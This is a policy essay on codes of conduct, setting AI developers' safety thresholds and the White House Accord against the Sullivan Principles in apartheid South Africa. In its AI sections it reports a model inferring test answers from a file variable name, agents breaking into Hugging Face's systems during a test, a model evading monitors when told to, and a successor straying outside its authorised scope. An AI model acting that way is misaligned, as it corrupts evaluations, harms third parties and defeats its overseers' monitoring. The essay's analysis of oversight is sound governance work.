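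Customary local payments are less of a problem for a ban on bribery than they seem, because nearly every country forbids its officials to take bribes. A payment that everyone makes may therefore still be illegal where they make it. Under American law, a company can defend a payment to a foreign official if the host country's written law permits it, but not because the payment is customary. A harder case is an armed soldier who demands cash from a driver at a roadblock. Many company codes let the employee pay if someone's safety is at stake and require a report afterwards. This exception does not weaken the ban much, because the firm gains no business from the payment and the report lets others check how often employees use the exception.

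Research on software flaws is the most difficult of the three cases, because defenders and attackers start with the same work. Both look for a flaw that nobody has reported and may write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, to prove that it matters. The defender then tells the software's makers, while the attacker breaks into someone's system. A ban on writing exploits would therefore stop much legitimate security work, while a ban on entering systems without permission would not. But an AI developer whose model writes the exploit usually can't tell whether the user has permission, so it has to judge the user rather than the technique. Checking compliance would then mean looking at how the developer vets its users.

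### "Intolerable" risk in the Seoul commitments

The best-known use of "intolerable" in AI governance is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that each company promised to publish a safety framework with the thresholds at which it would deem a risk intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep a risk below its threshold.

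This promise is an outright ban in form, since it makes no exception for profitable models. It forbids a level of risk, but the firm sets that level, measures the risk and compares it with safeguards it designed itself. A company with a very high threshold could keep the promise without ever changing its plans. Some companies already had most of what the summit commitments required. OpenAI (2025) reported its Preparedness Framework as progress on the commitments, although it had published the first version in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit.

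One argument for letting firms set their own thresholds is that they know their models best. When OpenAI read the transcripts of one biology test, it found that some versions of its model had used the name of a variable in the test files to work out how many of the answers were correct. An official who saw only the scores would have missed this. Firms can also act faster than legislatures. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired two tests it used to detect a high level of hacking ability, because they had become too easy for new models. A statute that named those tests might have taken years to amend.

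These are good reasons to let developers help design the tests, but much weaker reasons to let them decide how much danger is acceptable. The people who would suffer from an engineered epidemic are mostly not a developer's customers or shareholders, and knowing how likely a model is to help an attacker does not give a company special authority to decide what risk the public should accept.

Developers also change the thresholds they set for themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but that under the framework it revised in April 2025, it could release a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards and would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. Under the clause itself, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it confirms that the rival has released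 such a system without comparable protection, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Even so, OpenAI's minimum could fall towards that of the least careful competitor.

The 2025 revision also dropped persuasion from the dangers covered by the framework, on the ground that it didn't meet the definition of severe harm. Harmful manipulation reappears in a companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside cyber offence, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The EU's code of practice requires developers to assess these four risks, which is probably why the companion document has a longer list than the one OpenAI chose for itself.

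### Three developers' thresholds for biological weapons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a threshold for models that would help people make biological weapons. The table compares the first level at which each company promised stronger safeguards, under the policies in force at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

| Developer | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | What the developer promised |
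|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Its "ASL-3" standards for security and for release |
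| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, in scenarios the company uses for reference | Stronger security for the model's weights, and a written safety case before general release |

All three companies were worried about much the same person, someone who lacks the skill to make a weapon alone. Suppose a model can teach a novice to grow a dangerous germ but can't help spread it. It would cross OpenAI's threshold, which concerns creating the threat. It might not cross Anthropic's, which also mentions deploying the weapon. Google DeepMind would have to estimate the extra harm in its scenarios, and an outsider without the scenarios can't repeat the estimate. Only OpenAI judges how much a model adds against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Even if other AI models come to give the same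 help, OpenAI therefore can't argue that its own model adds nothing.

Each of the three thresholds marks the point where the developer must take more precautions, but none forbids the capability. OpenAI comes closer to a prohibition at its next level, "Critical", where it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat, or could carry out the whole production process when connected to laboratory equipment.

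Governments could have set a common threshold. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says 27 countries agreed at the end of the Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons. More than two years later, OpenAI was still calling for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. The company said it could not tell whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

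### The campaign for red lines

Some scientists and campaigners want governments to set the limits instead. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records that participants at a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, called for limits on AI development. Their statement was largely about capabilities. For example, they said that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.

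A larger campaign followed on 22 September 2025, when Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. About 200 politicians and scientists signed at first, and the organisers later counted more than 300 prominent supporters and 90 organisations. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026.

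Computerworld's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* lists possible bans from the Red Lines campaign. Some would forbid people from putting AI in command of nuclear weapons, using it in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance, passing it off as a human, or releasing uncontrolled hacking agents that disrupt critical infrastructure. Others would forbid AI systems that copy themselves autonomously or that can't be shut down at once if people lose control of them. A developer could adopt some of these bans in its own code, but the ban on AI in nuclear command is mainly a matter for the few governments that have nuclear weapons.

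Critics can object that such lines are too vague to obey. Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines* notes that the call suggests prohibitions without specifying which ones governments should adopt. According to Fast Company's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025), the campaign nevertheless presents them as narrow and operational. The objection is fair for some items but not others. "Mass surveillance" could cover a secret police force or a city's traffic cameras, so a drafter would need to settle who is watched, how closely and under what authority. Immediate shutdown is much more precise, because a tester can try to switch the system off.

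Supporters of red lines answer the charge of vagueness by saying that experience will make them more precise. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on an expert discussion in Athens, proposes developing red lines together with systems for monitoring incidents, so that evidence about real harm helps governments refine and enforce the bans. This seems right for impersonation, where there will be many small cases to learn from. For an engineered epidemic, governments would have to learn from near misses, which companies have the most reason to keep quiet about.

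### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

In 2026 a developer's most severe threshold became relevant to an actual model. OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it passes either of two tests. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. As with biology, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. It also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold.

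OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company also announced stricter security and paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, while other work continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

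On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a longer interruption. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and restarted on 28 August. The threshold doesn't fully explain the interruption, because OpenAI later described the two-week pause as a response to a July incident in which agents running on another OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

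OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) placed the model at the Critical level. In the supporting tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and the usual research tools but no ideas for how to reach it. After 29 hours, Astra could take control of a computer through a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the normal protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI did not use that result to argue for the lower level, although it is easier to classify a model honestly when the classification doesn't prevent its release.

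OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The public version reviewed code for security problems but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers received the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

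OpenAI may release a Critical model once its leaders judge that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the threshold did not forbid release. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The public summary of the report on Astra's safeguards leaves out details that might help attackers, so outsiders cannot fully check the judgment on which the release depended.

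The threshold also did not stop development for long. OpenAI promised to halt only until it had specified the safeguards. If the controls it announced on 7 August count as a specification, the promise required a complete halt of less than a day; otherwise, OpenAI should have stopped all work on Astra but did not. The framework gives example safeguards for the High level but not for Critical, so it is unclear from the text which reading is correct.

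An older rule might not have changed the result either. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed release only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The company could have argued that a version of Astra with its hacking functions blocked met that limit. The Beijing statement would have been much harder to satisfy, because it said no system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks, however few people could use that ability.

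In practice the threshold forbade running or releasing Astra without extra precautions. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for its predecessor, and further filters backed up the refusals. But OpenAI also reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

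The block on exploits for ordinary users came closest to an outright ban, but OpenAI presented it as an arrangement for the launch, not a lasting limit. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* records that the company later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, not because it had reached a new level of ability.

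## How a commitment is worded

OpenAI promised to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified safeguards, but the promise was too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept it in the case of Astra. Clearer wording helps other people detect a breach, though it doesn't make a firm more honest. Wording can also matter in law, since one rule of EU consumer law covers only commitments in codes of conduct that are firm and verifiable.

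### What a checkable commitment contains

Nobody could show that a developer had broken a promise to take the security of its model weights seriously. A promise that can be checked would be: "By 1 March each year, Company A will hire an outside firm to try to steal the weights of its most capable model, and by 1 May it will publish the firm's name and findings." Anyone can look for the findings on 2 May, and if they aren't there, Company A has broken its promise.

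The longer sentence has a specific actor (Company A, not "the industry"), an act that leaves a trace, and a deadline. Its trigger, the event that brings the duty into force, is a calendar date. In other commitments the trigger might be a test result or the start of a training run, though outsiders usually can't see a training run start. The published findings are evidence that the company did what it promised. Most of the 2023 White House pledges did not require such evidence.

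Company A's sentence still lacks a consequence, such as a payment or a delayed release, and it leaves open who may change it. A company that can edit its commitments at will can avoid a breach by deleting the promise first, and developers have sometimes revised their policies without announcing it. A drafter should also settle when the promise ends. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies "intend" their pledges to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Because the companies state only an intention, they can change their minds. Two honest companies could also disagree about whether a law on some of the same topics had released them.

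### "Must", "will", "aim to" and "may"

"Must" expresses a duty and suits a rule that someone else imposes on the firm. A firm that binds itself usually writes "will", but people also use "will" for predictions. "We will publish our test results by June" is a promise, while "our safeguards will keep improving" is closer to a forecast. Drafters can avoid the confusion by using "will" only for acts within the firm's control.

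A firm that says it will "aim to" do something has promised only to try. It keeps that commitment if it tries and fails, and outsiders seldom know how hard it tried. "May" gives permission, so a firm can't breach it by acting or by not acting. But a "may" in one clause can override a "will" in another, as when OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards after a rival has released a dangerous model.

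Engineers who write internet standards had similar trouble with words such as "must" and "should". In 1997 Scott Bradner gave these words fixed meanings in a short memo for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the standards. "Must" marks an absolute requirement, "should" allows a departure for good reasons that the engineer has weighed, and "may" marks an option. An AI code could easily include a paragraph of similar definitions.

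### If a test shows X, we will do Y

Many promises about dangerous capabilities take an if-then form, in which a duty applies only if a given capability appears. The Seoul commitments come close to this. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they also call for companies to justify the limits they set. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky favored the form because developers need not slow down until a dangerous ability appears. The form also suits a pluralist code. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice make a pathogen can sign the same commitment as someone who expects it next year, because the doubter does not expect the duty to arise.

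The weak point is usually the "if", because the developer interprets its own test, as OpenAI did with Astra's refusals to answer biology questions. The commitment should therefore specify in advance how to count refusals, which version of the model to test and how hard the testers should try. It should also cover the case where nobody runs the test. A developer that never tests has no duty under the wording "If the test shows danger, we will add safeguards". The wording "Unless the test shows that the model is below the limit, we will not release it without these safeguards" requires safeguards before release even if the test is never run or its result is unclear.

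The "then" part of an if-then commitment needs to be worded as carefully as the "if" part. An outsider can check whether a developer kept a commitment such as "we will withdraw the model from customers within 24 hours", whereas "we will strengthen our safeguards" could mean almost anything.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the six executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,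 attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the accord's text. The accord has four controls: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The signatories say they believe in these controls whether or not the law requires them, and they word this as a commitment rather than a hope: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The table shows which elements of a checkable promise each control has, as the text stood in September.

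| Element | Monitoring | Internal team | Outside auditor | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Each company | Each company | Each company, with the auditor | Each company |
| Act | Vague: "robust internal controls" | Fairly clear: check the controls and fix faults | Fairly clear: assess the controls, by no set method | Clear: appoint a committee to oversee the work and receive reports |
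| Trigger | Training and deployment | A fault, for repairs; none for checks | None | A fault, for repairs; none for reports |
| Deadline | None | None | None | None |
| Evidence | None | None | An assessment, with no reported duty to publish it | Reports to the committee, with no reported duty to publish them |
| Consequence of a breach | None | None | None | None |
| Who may change it | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

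The words "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" in the monitoring control describe the purpose of the controls that the companies promised to put in place, although they seem to ban the conduct itself. If a model broke into a stranger's server, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face that July, its developer could reply that it had the controls and that they had failed once. It is also unclear whose intention counts, since a break-in that a user asked for is unintended from the victim's point of view but not from the user's.

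A similar phrase weakens the audit. The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", presumably by the company, so a company with weak controls that work as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document specifies neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings.

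### The audit control, rewritten

The following version is an illustration of how one company could word the audit control so that outsiders could check it:

> By 31 December 2026, Company A will appoint an outside auditor that has done no other paid work for it in the past three years, and will publish the auditor's name. In every calendar quarter, and before Company A first offers a new model to customers, the auditor will test whether the controls listed in Annex 1 stop the company's models from entering computer systems without the owners' permission. Company A will publish the auditor's own summary, including every failed test, within 14 days of each audit and before any release. If a control fails, Company A will disconnect the affected models from outside systems until the auditor confirms the repair. If Company A breaks this commitment, it will announce the breach within seven days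 and pay $10 million to a research fund that it does not control. Only the full board may change this text, after 60 days' public notice, and Company A will keep every earlier version online.

An outsider can check most of this without access to the company, by seeing whether the auditor's name is public on 1 January and whether the summary is public on the day of a release. "Without the owners' permission" replaces "in unintended ways" so that nobody has to guess at intentions. The audits are quarterly because the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so an audit only before release would have come too late.

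Outsiders still couldn't tell whether the auditor had tested well, and Company A might have to keep parts of Annex 1 secret to avoid helping attackers. The company could also dispute that a breach had occurred, so naming an arbitrator would make the commitment stronger.

The rewrite deliberately binds one company, because a joint promise by six competitors to hold back products would probably carry more antitrust risk than six separate promises. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the signatories' meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

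### What the meeting of 3 December added

On 3 December 2026, officials from Trump's AI task force met the signatories and set dates. The White House statement on the results uses different verbs for different items. According to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA, the companies "committed to" having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The wording on board review is weaker, since each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance with the Accord.

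A company that tried to have its committee meet by the end of January, but didn't manage it until March, has therefore not clearly broken its commitment. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) left out this distinction between trying to meet the deadline and meeting it, reporting that the companies "must" have the committees meet by then.

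According to a White House passage quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies also agreed to announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing internal technical controls" by 31 December. That deadline applies only to the announcement, so the monitoring itself still has no date. In the same passage, "unintended ways" became "unexpected ways". The change may be careless, but it could matter because a developer whose tests show that a model sometimes breaks into other systems can no longer call the next break-in unexpected.

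The new dates make the Accord much easier to check. From 1 January, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is, although the White House statement does not oblige the company to answer. The statement also does not require the auditor to publish anything, and it leaves open how independent the auditor must be and who may extend the dates. The minimum standards could be useful, but only if outsiders can read them. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House declined to publish a framework for evaluating AI models that it reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

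Companies still face no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). It has also become less clear which company is committed, because xAI signed in September but the White House listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, at the December meeting. The dates come from a government statement about the companies, so a company that missed one might dispute what it had agreed to. It could remove that doubt by publishing the dates as its own promise.

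### Precise and broad rules

Precise wording has drawbacks. A rule that refers to a particular test stops being useful once the test becomes too easy, as two of OpenAI's hacking tests did. Precise wording also makes it easier for developers to comply with what a rule says but not with its purpose. If Company A has to arrange an audit before it "releases" a model, it may offer the model to a million people as a "preview" without one. If a rule covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, engineers can use slightly less.

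A broadly worded commitment, such as one to maintain "robust internal controls", will still mean something in ten years, and a company can't escape it by relabelling a product. But the company can always answer a critic by saying that it considers its controls robust.

How well that answer works depends on who judges it. In *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing-home inspections in the United States and Australia. American inspectors had hundreds of detailed rules, while Australian inspectors had about thirty broad standards, such as a homelike environment. The Australian ratings were more consistent, partly because American inspectors could not keep so many rules in mind and each concentrated on a few. But Australia's inspectors visited the homes, talked to residents and had the authority to decide. The Accord has no such inspector, and until it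 has one, outsiders can do more with precise rules, even if some of them become outdated quickly.

A code can also combine broad and specific wording by putting a general duty in its main text and the current tests in an annex. If Company A calls its release a preview, it may satisfy the annex but still breach a general duty to test models before the public uses them. To keep the code up to date, the drafter could require a review every six months and keep the old rule in force until a new one replaces it, so that a late review leaves no gap. A published list of changes, with the old text, the new text and the reason, would let outsiders see whether a review had weakened the code.

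A company can weaken its code openly, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its framework. A notice period would help somewhat, because employees and customers could object before a change took effect. The code could also bar a company from changing a threshold while testing a model against it. Otherwise the company could raise the threshold just as the model was about to reach it.

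## The Sullivan Principles in South Africa

The Sullivan Principles were a short code for American companies in South Africa that began with a ban on racial segregation at work. South African law supported that segregation. Under apartheid, the system of white rule that lasted from 1948 to 1994, the state classified everyone by race, denied the Black majority the vote and reserved many skilled jobs for white workers. By the end of the 1970s, decades before the White House Accord called for outside audits, a consultancy was grading individual companies under the code and publishing the results.

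### From a call to leave to a code of conduct

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors in 1971. At his first shareholder meeting, an Episcopal bishop proposed that the company leave South Africa, and Sullivan spoke about the moral urgency of the question. The motion won 1.29% of the shares, according to *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman, 2003), a history of the Sullivan Principles and their monitoring. By 1975 Sullivan had not persuaded any company to withdraw, The Harvard Crimson reported, so he asked the heads of large companies to help him write a code of conduct instead.

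Many executives disliked even that. Webb (2023), in *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible*, found their letters in Sullivan's papers. Mobil's president warned of a confrontation between governments, and the head of Joy Manufacturing refused to put his nose into other countries' business. Twelve companies had signed when Sullivan published the code on 1 March 1977. It had six principles, which Quellen zur Geschichte der Menschenrechte's *The Sullivan Principles* reproduces in full:

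1. No segregation in eating, washing and work facilities.
2. Equal and fair employment practices.
3. Equal pay for equal or comparable work.
4. Training to prepare Black and other nonwhite workers, "in substantial numbers", for supervisory, administrative, clerical and technical jobs.
5. More Black and other nonwhite managers and supervisors.
6. Better housing, transport, schooling, recreation and health care for employees.

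The first principle bans segregation outright, and a visitor could check part of it by looking for signs on washroom doors. Equal pay is also a strict rule, but a company could satisfy it and still pay Black workers far less by keeping them in different jobs. The last three principles call for progress without specifying how much.

The first version of the principles stayed within South African law. It did not require companies to defy the rules that reserved jobs for whites or to challenge the pass laws, which controlled where Black people could go. It also did not require them to recognise unions, because several important companies refused to accept a union clause. The head of 3M promised to comply only as far as South African law and government policy allowed, an exception that a universal minimum is supposed to exclude.

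Sullivan then widened the code in stages. Under a 1978 supplement, companies were to remove all racial signs, pay well above the local minimum living level and support the repeal of discriminatory labour laws. The supplement also acknowledged Black workers' right to union representation, though Webb dates that clause to 1979. In December 1984 the signatories unanimously adopted a rule that committed them to lobby the government against apartheid, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985). This became the seventh principle. The companies could still pay taxes to the government and sell goods to its army.

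### How the grades worked

The signatories at first planned to publish only a combined report on everyone's progress. Investors wanted to know about particular companies, so Arthur D. Little, a consultancy in Massachusetts, began to publish individual grades. *The Sullivan Principles* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1986) reported that each company paid $1,200 to $8,400 a year for this, depending on its worldwide sales. The names of the grades changed over the years. Murray gives the following scale, with the results for 1991–92, when only 50 companies were left in the scheme.

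| Grade | Meaning | Share in 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Making good progress | Pass | 73% |
| Making progress | Lower pass | 19% |
| Needs to become more active, upper level | Below a pass, but not treated as a failure | 8% |
| Needs to become more active, lower level | Failure | None |

A company apparently had to satisfy the first three principles to pass. Otherwise, the consultancy combined its results across the code, so a company could fall short on one requirement and still pass. Some signatories were not graded because they had too few employees in South Africa or owned less than 19% of the business there.

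The grades depended mostly on what local managers wrote in a questionnaire. Outside auditors confirmed some figures, such as payroll, but the consultancy relied entirely on verified data only for community spending. It did no research of its own and never asked workers or unions for their views. Nor did it define "black" in its charts. In South Africa the term could mean only African workers, or it could also include people the state classed as Coloured or Indian, who faced different forms of discrimination.

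Many multinationals tied their South African managers' bonuses to the consultancy's grades, and managers complained that they could not tell how it arrived at them. By the early 1980s they had worked out that donations counted heavily, and they competed to pay for classrooms and ambulances while desegregation and promotion got less attention. Nobody graded what the donations achieved. Seidman concludes that the system rewarded effort rather than results.

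A company's grade could reveal little about its record on any one principle, such as its treatment of unions. BorgWarner, a maker of car parts, agreed in 1980 to negotiate with a union, which more than doubled the monthly minimum wage at its plant, but the company got a failing grade that October. Many companies with consistently high grades never recognised a union that represented Black workers.

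### Why companies signed

In June 1976 police fired on protesting students in Soweto, a Black township outside Johannesburg, and a national uprising followed. By the next spring, students were occupying buildings at several American universities to demand that the universities sell their shares in companies operating in South Africa. Harvard decided in 1977 to keep shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform. It needed a way to identify these companies, and Sullivan had just published the only code available. Other universities, pension funds, cities and state legislatures adopted similar policies.

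Harvard's committee on shareholder responsibility said companies should apply the Principles even if it reduced their profits, and counted at least 61 endorsers by April 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Text of the Corporation Statement*. Multinational Monitor counted 157 signatories in June 1985, but Seidman puts the number that year at 112, out of 250 American companies in South Africa.

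Some companies no longer considered the Sullivan Principles voluntary. *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles*, a 1984 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said many companies had spent more than $100,000 on paperwork alone. Others refused to pay or did not report, and the scheme dropped 30 of its 146 signatories in 1983. Companies that failed or left could expect many questions from investors.

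Legislation added to the pressure. Between 20 and 25 companies signed the Principles in the months after October 1984, compared with nine in the previous year. The Los Angeles Times' *More U.S. Firms Join Opposition to Apartheid* reported that Reid Weedon, who ran the grading, credited the many bills then before Congress. Some cities, including New York, also restricted their purchases from companies that did business in South Africa. Investors were also becoming stricter. By March 1986, 42 universities and colleges had adopted full divestment, which applied even to companies with the best grade.

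In October 1986 Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Reagan's veto. The act banned new American investment in South Africa and required American companies with more than 25 employees there to follow a code based on the Principles. A company that disobeyed risked a fine of up to $1 million. The act exempted Sullivan signatories from reporting to the government, which gave companies another reason to stay in the voluntary scheme.

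### What changed at work

Many companies began by removing segregation signs. In April 1977 Union Carbide told Sullivan that it had taken down all but one of its signs, which was on a women's toilet in a Johannesburg office building shared with other tenants. The company preferred not to publicize the change. Formal segregation seems to have declined quickly among the signatories, though the managers' canteens stayed mostly white because there were few Black managers.

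Promotion was slower. The share of supervisors at signatory companies whom the state classed as Black, Coloured or Asian rose from 3% in 1977 to 16% in 1993. Because this figure combines the three groups, it could rise without much benefit to African workers, who were the most excluded. General Motors upgraded white hourly workers when it promoted Black ones, so the gap between them remained. One Black employee there, Mlungwana Mini, told Webb that an apprenticeship board had turned him away from a skilled trade because it was "for the English". He won the promotion in 1985.

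Murray reports some gains in wages and conditions, but Seidman found no evidence that signatories narrowed the gap between average Black and white pay. Companies also set up many training programmes, but these did little to change who held skilled jobs, partly because South Africa was in recession for much of the period and companies were hiring few people.

Estimates of community spending vary widely. Seidman gives more than $15 million up to June 1985, Murray repeats a figure of $78 million from *Fortune*, and The Christian Science Monitor's *US pullouts hurt anti-apartheid groups* reports $200 million by December 1986. The different periods cannot explain a gap that large, so none of these totals is a reliable measure of what the code achieved.

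The state also resisted the ban on segregated facilities less than the ban's wording would suggest. South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, accepted the Principles, and in 1979 he campaigned to abolish "petty apartheid", the everyday rules about toilets, canteens and the like. That year the Wiehahn Commission, which the government had appointed to review labour law, recommended that the law stop requiring separate facilities at work and that Black workers be free to join registered unions. The government could make these concessions and still control land, movement and the vote.

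### Why Sullivan withdrew his support

In May 1985 Sullivan gave the South African government two years to end apartheid. If it did not, he would call on American companies to leave. He also gathered support from managers of pension and school funds, and the Los Angeles Times article *Sullivan Warns Withdrawal of U.S. Firms in S. Africa Could Snowball* put their commitments at $50 billion. By the deadline the government had repealed the pass laws, but it still classified people by race, segregated where they could live and excluded the Black majority from national elections.

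On 3 June 1987 Sullivan asked the nearly 200 remaining companies to leave within nine months. He also called for an American trade embargo and a break in diplomatic relations. He said companies had made great strides in equal opportunity, but the "main pillars of apartheid" were still standing. He admitted he had agonised over what would happen to Black workers, and he hoped companies would sell to buyers who would treat those workers equally.

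A council of 104 chief executives regretted Sullivan's decision and promised to keep following the Principles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*. The council's co-chairman, Allan Murray of Mobil, said they would now have to carry out the Principles "without Sullivan". The State Department also wanted the companies to stay. The grading continued until 1994, with fewer companies and little public attention.

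Leaving did not always help the workers, because a departing company usually sold its factories rather than closing them. Weedon described one manager who had raised his grade from the bottom to the top. The next day, the parent company announced that it had sold the business, and the new owners told him to stop running it as a charity.

### Critics and defenders

S. Prakash Sethi, a business ethicist, spent more than 12 years working on and studying the Principles, according to Carnegie Council's *S. Prakash Sethi*. He judged both their goals and their means to be seriously flawed. The code committed companies to working against a political system they did not control. Sethi wanted codes to concentrate on conduct a company directly controls, with targets that outsiders could hold the company to.

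His distinction explains part of the record, since a company can desegregate its own canteen but can only ask a government to extend the vote. It does not explain why promotion was so slow, because companies could largely choose their own supervisors, especially after the government began to relax the rules on reserved jobs.

As for the means, Sethi objected to the monitoring. He and Oliver Williams, who later served on the board that oversaw the Principles, argued that Sullivan had weakened the scheme by leaving most grading decisions to Weedon. They blamed pressure from the companies. In *Assessment of the Sullivan Principles As a Role Model*, Sethi and Williams (2000) ask for standards that are mandatory, transparent and open to outside validation. Sullivan's worldwide code of 1999 fell short of this. It committed companies to publish information about their conduct but did not provide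 for an outside grader, and it opened with a promise to respect the law.

Campaigners' more basic complaint was that the code helped companies stay in South Africa. Elizabeth Schmidt, an American anti-apartheid activist, called it "corporate camouflage". The code gave universities a middle course between keeping all their shares and selling them. When Multinational Monitor surveyed the largest American companies, most of those in South Africa pointed to their high grades under the code. Murray cites a report that some approved companies formed a secret committee to fight disinvestment. By 1985 South Africa's nonracial unions wanted foreign companies to leave, even though union members would lose jobs.

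The code probably delayed some withdrawals. The number depends on what universities would have done in 1977 without a code to rely on. Some might have sold their shares, but Sullivan's earlier campaign for withdrawal had not persuaded any company to leave.

Defenders replied that the code improved working conditions and made companies answer for their conduct. Some of Webb's interviewees support this. Pat Horn, a union activist, recalled that workers at signatory companies generally seemed better off than those at South African firms, and organisers used the code as a bargaining chip with multinationals. But Emma Mashinini, who led a union of shop and catering workers, called it "just good cosmetics for the outside world". Seidman recalls asking Black union activists about the Principles in the mid-1980s and most often hearing "The what?" The companies had to answer to American investors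 every year, but their own workers had no say in the grading.

### The code, the purchasing rules and the sanctions

It is fairly clear that few companies would have signed without outside pressure, because most joined only after investors and legislators began to threaten consequences. The code had more influence on what they did after signing. Investors wanted good grades but didn't specify how to earn them, and companies spent their money on what the graders counted. Without the code, they might have spent it elsewhere or left South Africa.

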